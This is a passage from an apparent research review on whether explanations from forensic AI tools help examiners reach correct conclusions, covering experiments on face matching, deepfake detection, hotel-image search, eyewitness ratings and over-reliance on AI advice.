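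The column of chances is the hardest to fill in. Explanation software can show what would happen if the noise finding were false, but not how often such findings are false in casework. A laboratory could estimate this from the recorded results of earlier checks. Until it has such records, the formula is more useful for ranking checks than for deciding when to stop. The formula also gives no value to a result that leaves the decision unchanged. But an expert who reports the likelihood ratio itself would benefit from a check that raised it from 20 to 2,000, even though both figures are above the threshold.

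### Explanations that let people verify an answer

Research on explanations in general supports using them to direct checks. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. In its example, a program says whether a maze has a way out. A user who receives only "yes" must either trust the program or solve the maze herself. If the program also draws the path, she can follow it in seconds and reject it if it crosses a wall. She then needs to solve only the mazes that the program got wrong. This can give complementary performance, in which the user and the program together are more accurate than either alone, even when the program is less accurate than the user.

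Fok and Weld tabulated 29 experimental tasks in which an AI adviser gave people explanations. In five of them, the explanation let people verify the AI's recommendation, and all five showed complementary performance. Only three of the other 24 did, and in those three, people also achieved it when they saw the AI's recommendation and confidence without an explanation. However, Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known, and the five tasks differ from the rest in more than their explanations. For example, several involved questions whose answers a reader could look up in a text.

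Most of the unsuccessful explanations listed the features that had influenced the AI. Such a list can seem plausible even when the answer is wrong. For example, a program might label a film review "positive" and highlight its praise for the special effects, although the reviewer ends by calling the film terrible. Users also sometimes reject a right answer because the reason given for it is bad.

By this standard, a bar chart of module contributions does not verify anything. It can still reduce the work of verification, which Fok and Weld also regard as useful. They expect that even a maze path with the last tenth missing would help. A chart that leads the examiner to the noise in one corner of the photograph saves her from examining everything, but she still has to do the check herself. Few forensic checks are as conclusive as following a path through a maze. Test pictures from the same phone,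 for example, might show a similar noise pattern and still leave room for doubt.

Fok and Weld also argue that, for a single decision, an explanation's faithfulness matters less than whether it allows verification. For example, a valid path through a maze proves that the maze has a way out, however the program found the path. This argument applies only partly to forensic modules, because a check on the noise tests one finding and not the whole conclusion. The examiner still needs a faithful explanation to know that the conclusion depended on the noise.

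Verification can also be one-sided. A path that crosses a wall does not prove that the maze has no exit, just as discrediting the noise finding does not prove that the photograph is authentic. Fok and Weld expect that people would need to see the shortest path to each of three exits to tell which is nearest. An examiner choosing between "edited", "fully AI-generated" and "authentic" needs a similar comparison.

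### Evidence for and against every hypothesis

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) proposes "evaluative AI", software that would provide that comparison instead of a recommendation. The software may narrow the possibilities, but the user decides which hypothesis to explore and then sees the evidence for and against it. Miller sketches an interface for diagnosing skin lesions that reduces seven possible diagnoses to three. For basal cell carcinoma, one of the three, it lists the lesion's location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding as evidence for, and its asymmetry, itchiness and recent change of colour as evidence against. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) presents a working tool that applies the same idea to skin images, using weights of evidence.

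Miller argues that a recommendation fixes attention on one answer, and the usual explanation then justifies that answer. He cites Rudolph's study of trainee anaesthetists. Those who fixated on their first idea did badly, but those who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better. The trainees who made the best decisions quickly formed a hypothesis and then looked for evidence against it.

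For the photograph, this approach would split "authentic" into more specific hypotheses, such as that the phone blurred the background in portrait mode, or that the region received no special treatment. The noise and compression findings count strongly against the second hypothesis but perhaps hardly at all against the first. The examiner then knows to find out whether portrait mode was on, which they would not have learned from a single bar labelled "noise".

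Miller intends evaluative AI for infrequent, medium- or high-stakes decisions that people have time to consider. That describes much casework, though not the sorting of thousands of seized images. He concedes that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too, and that the approach will probably take more effort. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, likewise warns that decision-makers may prefer the ease of a simple recommendation.

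Le and colleagues tested the proposal with 302 lay people, who judged whether each of 12 houses had sold for a low, medium or high price. One group saw the model's prediction and the weights of evidence for it. A second group saw the same weights without the prediction, and a third saw the weights for all three price ranges, also without the prediction. The researchers chose the houses so that the model was wrong about half of them.

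| Measure | Prediction and its evidence | Evidence for a hidden prediction | Evidence for every range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Disagreed with the model when it was right | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Time in minutes | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

The Brier score measures how far people's stated confidence was from the truth. Showing evidence for every range gave the best score and took no longer. Compared with the group that saw predictions, these participants gave answers that matched wrong predictions about 21 percentage points less often, but differed from right ones about 7 points more often. This produces more correct decisions overall when the model is wrong half the time. If the same rates held for a more accurate model, it would produce fewer once the model erred in less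 than about a quarter of cases. A laboratory with a very accurate system might therefore lose accuracy by hiding the system's conclusion, although it could still accept this if false accusations were the worse error.

The design also did not protect participants from misleading evidence. For one house, all the evidence for "medium" was positive and there was strong evidence against "high", so participants chose "medium", although the correct answer was "high". Comparing hypotheses can't show that the findings are wrong, so the examiner still needs checks.

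A later experiment was less favourable. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme, with simulated AI help that was right 70% of the time. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the designs of the AI help, but participants who explored evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for those who received only a recommendation.

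The designs did differ in how much evidence people required before saying yes. On the scale used, zero is neutral and higher values mean more caution. People without AI help scored about 1.16. A recommendation lowered this by 0.19, and a recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. Exploring evidence without a recommendation lowered it by 0.09, too little to distinguish from no help. Knowledge of the task did not protect against the shift. In a forensic setting, a lower threshold means more false identifications and fewer misses. However, these participants began very cautious, and even the largest shift left them well above neutral. The effect could be more harmful among examiners who already accept weak evidence.

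Both experiments used lay people and everyday material, so they say little about whether such designs make forensic decisions more accurate.

### Designs for bullets, DNA and case files

*Hierarchical Decision Ensemble(s)* (Krishnan and Hofmann, 2021) describes the most detailed forensic design, which is for comparing bullets. It considers pistols whose barrels have six raised ridges, called lands, each of which scratches its own strip of the bullet. Software scans every strip, takes a cross-section near the bullet's base, cuts off the grooves on either side and removes the curvature, leaving a "signature" of fine scratches. A model made up of many decision trees scores each of the 36 possible pairs of strips between two bullets from 0 to 1, and these scores are combined into a single score for the two bullets. If both came from the same gun, six pairs should score close to 1.

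In the interface, the examiner starts with the score for the two bullets, then opens the scores for pairs of strips, the aligned signatures, the positions of the grooves, the cross-sections and finally the scans. In Krishnan and Hofmann's example, five of the six expected pairs score close to 1 but the other scores only about 0.6, so the examiner would investigate that pair. The software may have put the edge of a groove in the wrong place, taken the cross-section at a bad spot or misaligned the signatures, or a strip may be damaged.

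Her next step would depend on the result. If a groove is misplaced, she could fix it and rerun the comparison. If a strip is damaged, she may have to leave it out as uninformative. If she finds no problem, the low score stands as evidence against a common source. This is close to the five-step procedure, with pairs of strips as the modules. But an examiner who expects a match has a reason to investigate only the low score, and would then miss an error in one of the five high scores. She should apply the same checks to at least some of the high-scoring pairs.

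Krishnan and Hofmann show the examiner the model's scores first and the scans last. Citing earlier psychological research, they argue that an examiner who has already formed an opinion from the scans would be more likely to override the model. But this order also prevents her from forming an independent judgment before she sees the scores, which may be a serious drawback if the model is wrong.

Genetic attribution tries to identify the laboratory that engineered a piece of DNA. In this field, the expert's next check can be a database search. *Tracing engineered biothreats with AI forensics*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, reports that the best system in a 2021 competition chose the right laboratory from more than 1,300 in 81.9% of cases. Most such systems give no verifiable reasons for their answers. PlasmidHawk, from Rice University, is close to the best in accuracy and also identifies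 the DNA fragments that support its answer.

An investigator can search for those fragments in sequences from other laboratories. The article gives the example of a fragment that appears unique to one laboratory but is common in contamination found in many. The search would expose that error, but it would not show that someone had planted a fragment to incriminate another laboratory. The real source may also be missing from the system's training data. In either case, the investigator would need other evidence, such as the pattern of an outbreak or intelligence reports.

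Case files allow an even more direct check. *CHARLIE* (Carneiro, Meirelles and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that the forensic institute of the Civil Police in Brazil's Federal District runs on its own computers. A language model extracts facts from large collections of reports. The software splits each request into a small query for each fact in each document, so extracting ten facts from 2,000 reports would need 20,000 queries. It stores every answer with a link to the source document. Before the software writes a summary, a validation step checks for missing fields, inconsistencies and signs of invented content, and can run the process again.

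If the summary states that a collision involved a motorcycle, the analyst can open the linked report to check. Fok and Weld recommend this kind of verification, but it is one-sided too. She can use the links to test the facts that the system extracted, but not to find those it missed. To estimate how many it missed, she would have to read a random sample of reports in full. The institute has used the system for four consecutive annual reports on traffic accidents, which shows that it is practical but does not establish its error rate.

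### When the modules disagree

Some conflicts between modules are too serious for the software to resolve by arithmetic. In a position paper, Boato and colleagues propose that the software should then abstain and pass the item to a person. They describe an AI "orchestrator" that selects forensic tools, accounts for their reliability and overlap, and gives no verdict when the evidence is weak or contradictory. Statistical methods such as conformal prediction can limit the orchestrator's error rate if new cases resemble those used for calibration.

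An abstention alone is of little use to the examiner. Boato and colleagues want explanations to specify which signal a tool detected, how it measured the signal and why the signal indicates manipulation. The first two would let her repeat the measurement. Boato and colleagues also call for a record of every tool, version and setting, so that another expert can reproduce the analysis.

Abstaining may also affect how people treat the advice they do receive. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people made a series of personal finance decisions with an AI adviser that either always gave advice or sometimes withheld it at random. As in much forensic work, they never learned whether they had been right. Abstention made people who considered themselves experts more willing to accept the remaining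 advice, and tended to make others less willing. All the advice was sound, so greater acceptance was an improvement. If a forensic system is sometimes wrong, the same effect could lead experts to trust it too much.

Showing people that model outputs conflict may not change their decisions. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged used-car prices with an AI that combined an assessment of photographs with one of technical specifications. The AI was right in 75% of cases whether or not the two assessments agreed, but participants followed it more often when they could see that the assessments agreed. Seeing a disagreement did not change their decisions.

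Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate outputs only when they conflict, stating what the conflict means for the system's reliability, and explaining the conflict itself rather than arguing each side separately. Hiding outputs that agree would be difficult in forensic work, because an expert must be able to account for every result. The other two suggestions are easier to adopt. For the photograph, the software could display the conflict together with a check: "The metadata contradict the noise and compression findings. An original file from the phone could resolve this."

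### What practitioners need from a tool

In a talk announced by CSIRO (2025), Australia's national science agency, Matthew Wright of the Rochester Institute of Technology presented conclusions from studies with 30 US intelligence analysts, 24 US journalists and 11 journalists from Bangladesh. He concluded that these professionals need a single tool for media forensics, and proposed organising its interface around a structured map of the field's concepts to help users navigate it. An examiner who has to switch between separate programs for metadata, noise and provenance will find it harder to see which findings overlap.

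Fact-checkers often struggle even to interpret confidence scores, according to anlen and Wojciak, who recommend that tools identify the moments or regions where manipulation occurred, describe their training data and explain their limits. The location shows users where to look, and the limits help them decide whether to take the finding seriously.

Even a well-explained output still has to become a forensic conclusion. Bollé, in *Evaluating Results from Automated Systems in Forensic Science*, sets out three levels of evaluation that he developed with Casey and Jacquet:

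- *Performance*: whether the system suits the question and the data. For the photograph, an examiner would want to know how the classifier performs on pictures from this type of phone.
- *Understandability*: whether the user understands what the output means, for example that a score of 0.87 is not an 87% probability of manipulation.
- *Forensic evaluation*: what conclusion the output justifies, and on what assumptions. Treating the noise finding as evidence of an edit assumes that the phone did not cause it.

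The checks described here belong mainly to the third level. Bollé argues that writing out the reasoning from output to conclusion exposes its assumptions, which the expert can then test. Users currently have to do this themselves, and they may lack the expertise or skip it altogether. Bollé therefore recommends building support for all three levels into the software. A program could recalculate the photograph's likelihood ratio leaving out each finding and each overlapping group in turn, mark those whose removal would change the decision, and block the final report until the examiner had recorded a check for each marked item or a reason for omitting it.

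## Do explanations improve decisions on forensic tasks?

There appears to be no direct evidence that module-level explanations help working examiners reach more correct conclusions. The closest experiments tested heat maps, similarity scores and probability graphics, mostly on lay people, and found small gains in accuracy or none. The machine's conclusion had a larger effect than any explanation of it. People did better when the machine was right and were misled when it was wrong, sometimes on items that most people judge correctly without help.

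### What a convincing test needs

The participants should be working examiners, because lay people lack their training and have little to lose from a mistake. The researchers have to know the truth about every item, which is rarely known in casework, so they must make the items themselves or document where each one came from.

The test also needs enough items on which the system errs. If the system is right 95% of the time, an examiner who judges 40 files will meet about two errors, too few to show whether an explanation helped her notice them. Researchers can add errors, but then the mix no longer resembles casework. They should therefore report results separately for right and wrong outputs. Suppose an explanation raises examiners' accuracy by 2 points when the system is right and lowers it by 10 points when the system is wrong. The overall effect depends on how often the system is right:

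- right in 95% of cases: 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 10 = +1.4 points
- right in 75% of cases: 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 10 = −1.0 points

The explanation improves accuracy overall if the system is right in more than about 83% of cases. A single average from one experiment would not show that the effect depends on the system's accuracy.

A study of whether explanations help should test examiners under three conditions: without the system, with its conclusion only, and with its conclusion and an explanation. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) defines the behavioural value of an explanation as the average difference in people's accuracy with and without it. For a forensic system, that is the difference between the second and third conditions. Comparing the third with the first would also include the effect of the conclusion. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*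 (2025) used this design in sleep medicine, comparing manual work, an opaque system and a transparent one.

A fourth condition with a sham explanation would be worth adding. *Explanations are a Means to an End* reanalyses an older experiment in which people tried to recognise deceptive texts. Some saw similar example texts, some saw the words that had influenced the AI, and some saw words highlighted at random. All three displays reliably improved their decisions. Random highlights contain no information about the text, so at least part of the benefit must have come from something other than the content of the explanation, perhaps closer reading. In a forensic test, the sham could be a bar chart with the contributions shuffled among the modules. If examiners did as well with that chart as with the real one, any benefit from the real chart would not be due to its content.

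A search of recent preprints found no experiment that tests module-level explanations on working examiners in this way. The expert review of GUARDIAN's findings met part of the standard by using specialists and known answers, but it involved no explanations.

### Heat maps for identifying hotel rooms

TraffickCam is a search engine that helps analysts fight human trafficking by identifying the hotel room in a photograph, such as one from an online advertisement. A neural network compares the photograph with a large database and ranks the most similar images. The top results are often wrong because different hotels can have similar rooms, so the user has to compare the details.

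Wazzan, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of AI-Generated Visual Explanations on Decision-Making for Image Matching*, tested whether explanations make this easier. They recruited 54 people on a college campus and gave half of them a button that opened a heat map for any result. The map highlighted the regions that contributed most to the similarity between the two pictures. In one example, it highlighted the striped scarves across two hotel beds. The stripes differ on closer inspection, and so do the lamps outside the highlighted area, so the rooms do not match. This is close to what an examiner needs, because the heat map leads her to a detail she can check in seconds.

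Participants tried to identify the hotels in two easy and two hard photographs, and could list several candidates for each. They scored 1 if the correct hotel was first on their list, 0.5 if it was second, and 0 if it was missing.

| | Ranking only | Ranking and heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Score, easy photographs | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Score, hard photographs | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Time, hard photographs | 162 seconds | 180 seconds |
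| Confidence, hard photographs (1 to 5) | 3.28 | 3.03 |

None of these differences between the groups was statistically significant. The easy photographs could hardly have shown a benefit, because nearly everyone got them right. There were only two hard photographs and a few dozen people, too few to rule out a useful gain.

Wazzan and colleagues also left nine people out of the analysis, seven of them because they had access to the heat maps but never opened one. Excluding those seven makes the comparison less reliable, because people who choose to open an explanation may be more careful in other ways. The seven were also about a quarter of the group with heat maps, and the heat maps couldn't have helped them.

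The participants who did use the maps often used them to confirm what they already thought. Ten of them had shown a good understanding of image search before the test. Five of the ten described the heat map as a key part of their method, and three of those five used it for confirmation. One of the others opened it when unable to tell why an image ranked so high, which is a better use for an examiner because it starts from a doubt about the system. Participants who understood image search were less confident with heat maps available than similar participants without them (a median of 3 against 4), but they were no less accurate.

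The study compared rankings with and without explanations, so it does not show how well people could do without the system. None of the participants was recruited as a trafficking analyst, and an analyst who knows which furnishings hotel chains share might benefit more from the maps.

### AI help with eyewitness identifications

*Does Artificial Intelligence (AI) Assistance Mitigate Biased Evaluations of Eyewitness Identifications?* (Kelso, Grabman and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier and much larger experiment on a known bias. People tend to doubt a confident eyewitness more when the witness explains a lineup choice by citing a visible feature ("I remember his eyes") than when the witness simply reports recognition ("I remember him"). In the experiment, 1,010 people rated how likely such identifications were to be correct. One group had no AI help. The others saw an AI's estimate of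 that likelihood, the estimate with a graphical explanation, or a "cognitive forcing" design, which is meant to make people think before they accept advice.

This design includes all three necessary conditions, and the explanation did not improve on the plain estimate, which reduced the bias more than either of the more elaborate versions. In every group with AI help, people resisted the AI's advice more when the witness had mentioned a feature.

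However, the participants judged only correct identifications that witnesses had made with high confidence, so someone who believed every witness would have done very well. The AI's estimates were all between 63% and 86%. The experiment therefore shows that AI help can move people's ratings in the right direction when the AI is right, but not that it helps them tell a correct identification from a mistaken one. Kelso and colleagues call whether it does an important question for later work. For a court it is the main question, because a mistaken identification can lead to an innocent person being convicted.

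### What happens when people see only the conclusion

The evidence on how people handle a system's errors is better for face matching, which means deciding whether two photographs show the same person, as a border officer does with a passport.

*Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022) reports five experiments on people recruited online in the UK. Each participant judged 84 pairs of faces alone and then another 84. For the second set, some participants first saw the decision of a simulated system based on a real face recognition program, while a control group continued without help. The most accurate version of the system was right on 97.6% of the pairs, and other versions were right on 92.9%, 90.5% and 54.8%.

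Help from systems that were right more than 90% of the time raised people's accuracy by 0.73 to 1.46 standard deviations over their own earlier performance. But they still did worse than the system alone, because they accepted many of its errors and overruled many of its correct decisions.

In the last experiment, one version of the system erred only on pairs that people find easy and judge with over 89% accuracy when unaided. Participants could have corrected most of these errors by ignoring the system, but they often failed to, which suggests that seeing its answer first changed how they looked at the faces or how much they relied on what they saw. An explanation would have to overcome this effect as well as supply information.

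Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, have since found the same pattern in three more experiments, with 94, 78 and 75 people not selected for expertise. The AI was right on about 93% of the pairs. In the first experiment, participants did better with the AI's predictions than without them, but the gain was not clear for those who believed the AI was right only 70% of the time. When a prediction was wrong, participants did worse than people without any help. On average, people working with the AI never beat the AI alone, although some individuals did.

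Real border officers see few impostors, so in the second experiment Kokje and colleagues compared blocks in which 50%, 10% or 5% of the pairs showed different people. Overall accuracy did not change significantly, but participants leaned towards answering "match" when impostors were rare. Researchers designing a forensic test should therefore also consider how often manipulated files occur in real casework, because an experiment in which half the files are fake may misrepresent the errors that examiners make when nearly all the files are genuine.

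The third experiment came closest to testing an explanation. Participants saw the AI's verdict in every block, and in half of the blocks they also saw its similarity score, such as "25%" for two faces that it rated as very different. The score raised accuracy by only 1.13%, and the gain came entirely from pairs on which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, accuracy was slightly lower with the score, but not significantly.

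The program called two faces a match if their similarity was at least 60%, and most of its errors had scores close to that threshold. Someone who knew this could have treated a 58% or a 62% as a reason to look again, but participants who saw the scores became more certain of their answers. Forensic software would probably be better if it displayed how close a result is to the threshold, so that users don't have to work it out from a percentage.

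Carragher and Hancock had also tested similarity ratings, which according to Kokje and colleagues brought no overall advantage in that study either. But a similarity score is a poor stand-in for a module-level explanation because, as Kokje and colleagues point out, it does not show which features of the faces mattered, so it gives the user nothing specific to check.

### Do professionals respond in the same way?

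In face matching, whether professionals outperform untrained people depends on the profession. Carragher and Hancock cite a 2014 study in which passport officers were no more accurate on average than untrained people, though individual officers' scores ranged from 57% to 95%. In a 2015 study, officers who used face recognition software every day chose from lists of eight candidate faces returned by such software. Both the officers and a group of students made errors on more than half of the lists. But Kokje and colleagues note that trained forensic face examiners do outperform untrained people. Results from online volunteers may therefore apply fairly well to passport officers but less well to forensic examiners.

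Firearms examination provides evidence on how seeing a conclusion affects experts, although the conclusion came from a colleague and not a machine. In many laboratories, a second examiner verifies the first one's result. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* describes a European study of casework in which the odds that the second examiner disagreed were five times as high if she did not know the first conclusion. For example, if examiners who knew it disagreed in 5% of cases, those who did not would disagree in about 21%. The effect was stronger when the first examiner had higher professional status.

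This was casework, so the correct answers were unknown, and more disagreement does not necessarily mean more accuracy. But the same source describes a proficiency test with known answers, in which an examiner wrongly reported a match. A colleague who knew the examiner's conclusion had checked it and agreed. Training alone evidently doesn't make experts immune to a suggested answer, and software with a reputation for accuracy might influence them the way a senior colleague does.

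### Investigators using public authentication tools

In the most relevant recent study in media authentication, *How Effective Are Publicly Accessible Deepfake Detection Tools?* (Rettinger, Beaumont and colleagues, 2026), only two investigators, both with law enforcement experience, evaluated six free tools. Three were forensic platforms that run several analyses of an image, such as noise analysis, compression analysis and a search for copied regions. They display the results as overlays without a verdict, so the investigator has to combine them herself. The other three were AI classifiers that give a verdict and a confidence score.

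| Tool or person | Images | Fakes detected | Real images cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forensically, read by an investigator | Set 1 | 83% | 70% |
| FotoForensics, read by an investigator | Set 1 | 84% | 57% |
| InVID & WeVerify, read by an investigator | Set 1 | 87% | 38% |
| FaceOnLive, AI classifier | Set 2 | 70% | 92% |
| Bitmind, AI classifier | Set 2 | 52% | 92% |
| DecopyAI, AI classifier | Set 2 | 48% | 93% |
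| One investigator without tools | Set 2 | 94% | 93% |

The results for the platforms show how hard it is to merge module outputs by eye. With InVID & WeVerify, an investigator called 62% of the real images fake, so such a verdict has a likelihood ratio of only 1.4 (0.87 ÷ 0.62). In one genuine photograph, several of the tool's analyses marked overlapping areas, and the investigator concluded that someone had manipulated it. The marks were actually caused by a brightly coloured object against a contrasting background. This is the double counting described earlier. A display that grouped the overlapping findings might have prevented it, but Rettinger and colleagues did not test one.

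The study cannot show that the investigators would have done better without the platforms, despite the result in the last row of the table. That unaided result comes from a single investigator, who examined a different set of images with only a zoom function. No one judged the same images both with and without a platform. In the abstract of a later conference version, Rettinger and colleagues claim only that this investigator had a higher "accuracy point estimate" than every classifier.

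The comparison with the classifiers is fairer, because both sides judged the same 150 images. It was still not a test of assistance, since the investigator finished all the judgments before anyone ran the tools. But the figures do allow an estimate of what seeing a classifier's verdict might have changed. The investigator and FaceOnLive, the best classifier, agreed on 77% of the images and were right on 97% of those. When they disagreed, the investigator was right 83% of the time. This gives three possible results:

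- If the investigator had always adopted the classifier's verdict, accuracy would have been 79%.
- Without the classifier, it was 94%.
- If the investigator had always known which of the two was right when they disagreed, it would have been about 98%.

The classifier could therefore have raised the investigator's score by at most 4 points and lowered it by up to 15. To get the full gain, an explanation would have needed to make the investigator change about six answers and keep the other 29 or so on which the two disagreed. That is hard even for a good explanation, and one that was merely persuasive would have done harm.

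Rettinger and colleagues recommend that investigators use several tools and escalate disagreements for further examination. That is sensible, but the 97% accuracy when investigator and classifier agree depends on the images. All three classifiers missed all ten pictures made with HeyGen, a commercial avatar generator. In a case with many such fakes, the investigator and classifier would agree on a wrong answer whenever the investigator missed one too.

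### Combining judgments that people made alone

Another way to use a machine is to have the person and the machine judge separately, then average their results. *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos* (Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian, 2026) tested this with 200 people recruited online and 95 detectors. Half the participants watched videos from DF40, a standard collection with well-lit faces. The other half watched CharadesDF, a new collection of everyday activities that volunteers had filmed at home, with face-swapped copies. Each person rated 60 videos, and each video received about six ratings.

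| Accuracy | DF40 | CharadesDF (home videos) |
|---|---|---|
| Average person | 74.3% | 78.4% |
| Average detector | 61.0% | 53.7% |
| People combined | 89.0% | 92.8% |
| Detectors combined | 86.9% | 60.7% |
| People and detectors combined | 94.1% | 92.4% |

On DF40, the mixture beat both the combined people and the combined detectors, which is complementary performance. It did not do so on the home videos, the low-quality videos that the paper's title refers to, because the detectors were so poor there that adding them made no real difference. Most of the improvement over a single person came from combining several people, which gained 14 to 15 points on both collections, so a laboratory with one examiner and one reviewer can't expect the same gain.

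Postiglione and colleagues emphasise that the mixture made no high-confidence errors, meaning ratings that were wrong by more than 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. The people's combined ratings had such errors on 1% to 2% of the videos, so the mixture did remove some serious mistakes. But this is partly a result of arithmetic, because the mixture is an equal average of the people's rating and the detectors' rating, and it can be wrong by more than 0.7 only if both are wrong by more than 0.4. The people's confident mistakes were mostly fakes that they took for real, while the detectors' few confident mistakes were all real videos that they labelled fake, so the two were rarely wrong about the same video.

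Nobody in this experiment saw a detector's output, so the gain on DF40 is not evidence that AI advice helps people. Research on face matching suggests that it matters whether people see the machine's output. Carragher and Hancock cite work in which averaging independent human and machine judgments gave better results than either alone, but participants in their own experiments, who saw the machine's answer first, did worse than the machine. In *Deepfake Detection by Human Crowds, Machines, and Machine-informed Crowds*, which reports two online studies of deepfake videos with 15,016 people, Groh, Epstein and colleagues (2021) also found that combining human and machine judgments raised accuracy, but that seeing a wrong prediction sometimes lowered it.

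This makes it difficult to use explanations to direct an examiner's checks. To protect her independence, she would have to record her opinion before seeing the system's conclusion, but then she could not use the explanation to decide where to look first. The software could perhaps list the places and properties to examine without revealing the score or which conclusion each module's output supported, but none of these experiments tested this.

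The results also don't measure how well people detect fakes in general. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) reviewed nine earlier studies of photorealistic fake faces and found that untrained people often performed near chance on high-quality ones. Postiglione and colleagues used video, where a face swap has more chances to go wrong. Someone examining only a still image may have much less to contribute to a mixture.

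### An expert system that interprets authentication results

Magnet Verify, a commercial product from Magnet Forensics, already offers this kind of explanation. It runs tests on a media file's structure and metadata and provides over 50 data points. Its automated analysis combines these into a short written conclusion, such as strong support that a file is not the camera's original and support that a particular video editor last encoded it. According to Magnet Forensics' *Making media authentication easier to understand with automated analysis*, users can trace every result to the contributing tests and the path through a decision tree.

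The company's own team evaluated this system and published the study in the *Journal of Forensic Sciences*. Its announcement, Magnet Forensics' *Evaluating the use of a novel expert system*, reports that the system performs "22% better than a human" at interpreting complex authentication results. The announcement doesn't give the number of examiners or files, or explain what the percentage measures. For example, if examiners interpreted 70% of the results correctly, an improvement of 22 percentage points would give the system a score of 92%, while a relative improvement of 22% would give it about 85%.

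The study compared the system's interpretation with people's, so even a large and well-measured advantage would not show whether the system's explanations help examiners. *A tale of two outputs* (Braun, 2026), an announcement for a company webinar on what appears to be the same research, calls it a "head-to-head battle of man vs machine". A test of assistance would need a third group, examiners who saw both the test results and the system's explained conclusion. In the face-matching experiments, the system was better than most people, but people who used it still did worse than the system alone, so the third group's results cannot be inferred from the other two.

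If the system interprets the results better than examiners do, an examiner who overrules it will usually be wrong unless she has evidence that it lacks, such as the witness's account, the original phone or knowledge of how an app handles files. An explanation would be most useful if it helped her see whether that evidence affects any of the tests the conclusion depends on.

Magnet Forensics is well placed to run the missing experiment because it has a working system with traceable conclusions and customers who are professional file examiners. It could give one group of examiners the raw test results, a second group the results and the written conclusion, and a third group both of these plus the decision path. The files would have to include some that the system misinterprets. Because the company sells the product, independent researchers should choose the files and analyse the answers.

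### Why high ratings do not show better decisions

Asking people whether they like an explanation is much easier than measuring how it affects their accuracy. A questionnaire doesn't require files with known answers or examples of system errors. Developers can ask whether the display was clear, whether it increased confidence and whether people would use it again. The answers are useful, because an examiner is unlikely to benefit from a display that she can't understand or refuses to open. But people may rate an explanation highly whether it improves their decisions, worsens them or has no effect.

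Experiments that measured both confidence and accuracy show that confidence can change with little or no change in accuracy. In the third face-matching experiment by Kokje and colleagues, similarity scores made people choose "definite" more often when judging pairs. The scores hardly changed accuracy, and people did not rate the AI as more useful when it provided them. In the hotel experiment, participants who understood image search became less confident with heat maps but no less accurate. Postiglione and colleagues found that people's ratings of their own skill at spotting deepfakes, given before the test, were unrelated to their performance.

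Whether people find an AI useful can also determine whether its advice has any effect. In the eyewitness experiment, AI help removed the bias only among people who considered the AI very useful. Those who distrusted it remained as biased as before. Kelso and colleagues did not assign people to find the AI useful, so the rating may identify those who were already inclined to follow advice. The result therefore doesn't establish that laboratories should persuade examiners that their software is useful. The AI's advice also always pointed in the right direction. If it had been wrong, the people who valued it most might have been the most misled.

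Examiners cannot easily correct their own ratings, because they seldom learn when a system has misled them. Imagine that an examiner works through 100 files with a system that is right on 90 of them:

| | Conclusion only | Conclusion with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct conclusions that she rejects | 2 of 90 | 0 of 90 |
| Wrong conclusions that she accepts | 4 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Her errors in total | 6 | 8 |
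| Files on which she and the system agree | 92 | 98 |

With the explanation, she makes more errors, but she agrees with the system more often and has fewer conflicts to resolve. The work seems smoother to her, so she would have good reason to rate the explanation highly. Someone would need the correct answers to see that it had doubled the number of wrong conclusions she accepted.

Praise for an explanation can be equally ambiguous. A participant in the sleep study wrote that the explanation "was the confirmation for me", which could describe someone who had really checked or someone who had stopped looking. To tell them apart, a laboratory could give an examiner files with known answers, including some the system got wrong, and record which findings she opened, what she checked and whether she changed her conclusion. It should also ask her opinion of the display before she learns her score,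 so that it can compare the two.

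## What do experiments in other expert work add?

Experiments in medicine and other fields suggest that explaining an AI's advice improves people's accuracy very little on average. The clearest benefit came when an explanation made a wrong answer easy to recognise, but most explanations do not do this.

Without direct tests on working forensic examiners, experiments in medicine are the closest substitute. Doctors reading scans and examiners studying photographs are both trained experts who judge visual evidence, and their mistakes can do serious harm. But examiners rarely find out whether they judged a file correctly, whereas doctors often learn how a patient fared. Medical tools also usually explain one model's output for one image, rather than how the outputs of several modules were combined. And many of the most informative experiments used volunteers recruited online, who had no relevant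 training and little at stake.

### Right and wrong advice, accepted or rejected

Complementary performance concerns total accuracy, while *appropriate reliance* means accepting an individual answer from the system when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

| | Person accepts the answer | Person rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| System is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
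| System is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

Over-reliance is slightly broader than over-trust because it also includes coincidental agreement and errors that no available evidence could have revealed. Someone who chose between "authentic" and "manipulated" by tossing a coin would agree with half of the system's wrong answers without trusting it. For this reason, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, used a task with four possible answers, so that guessing would match a wrong answer only 25% of the time.

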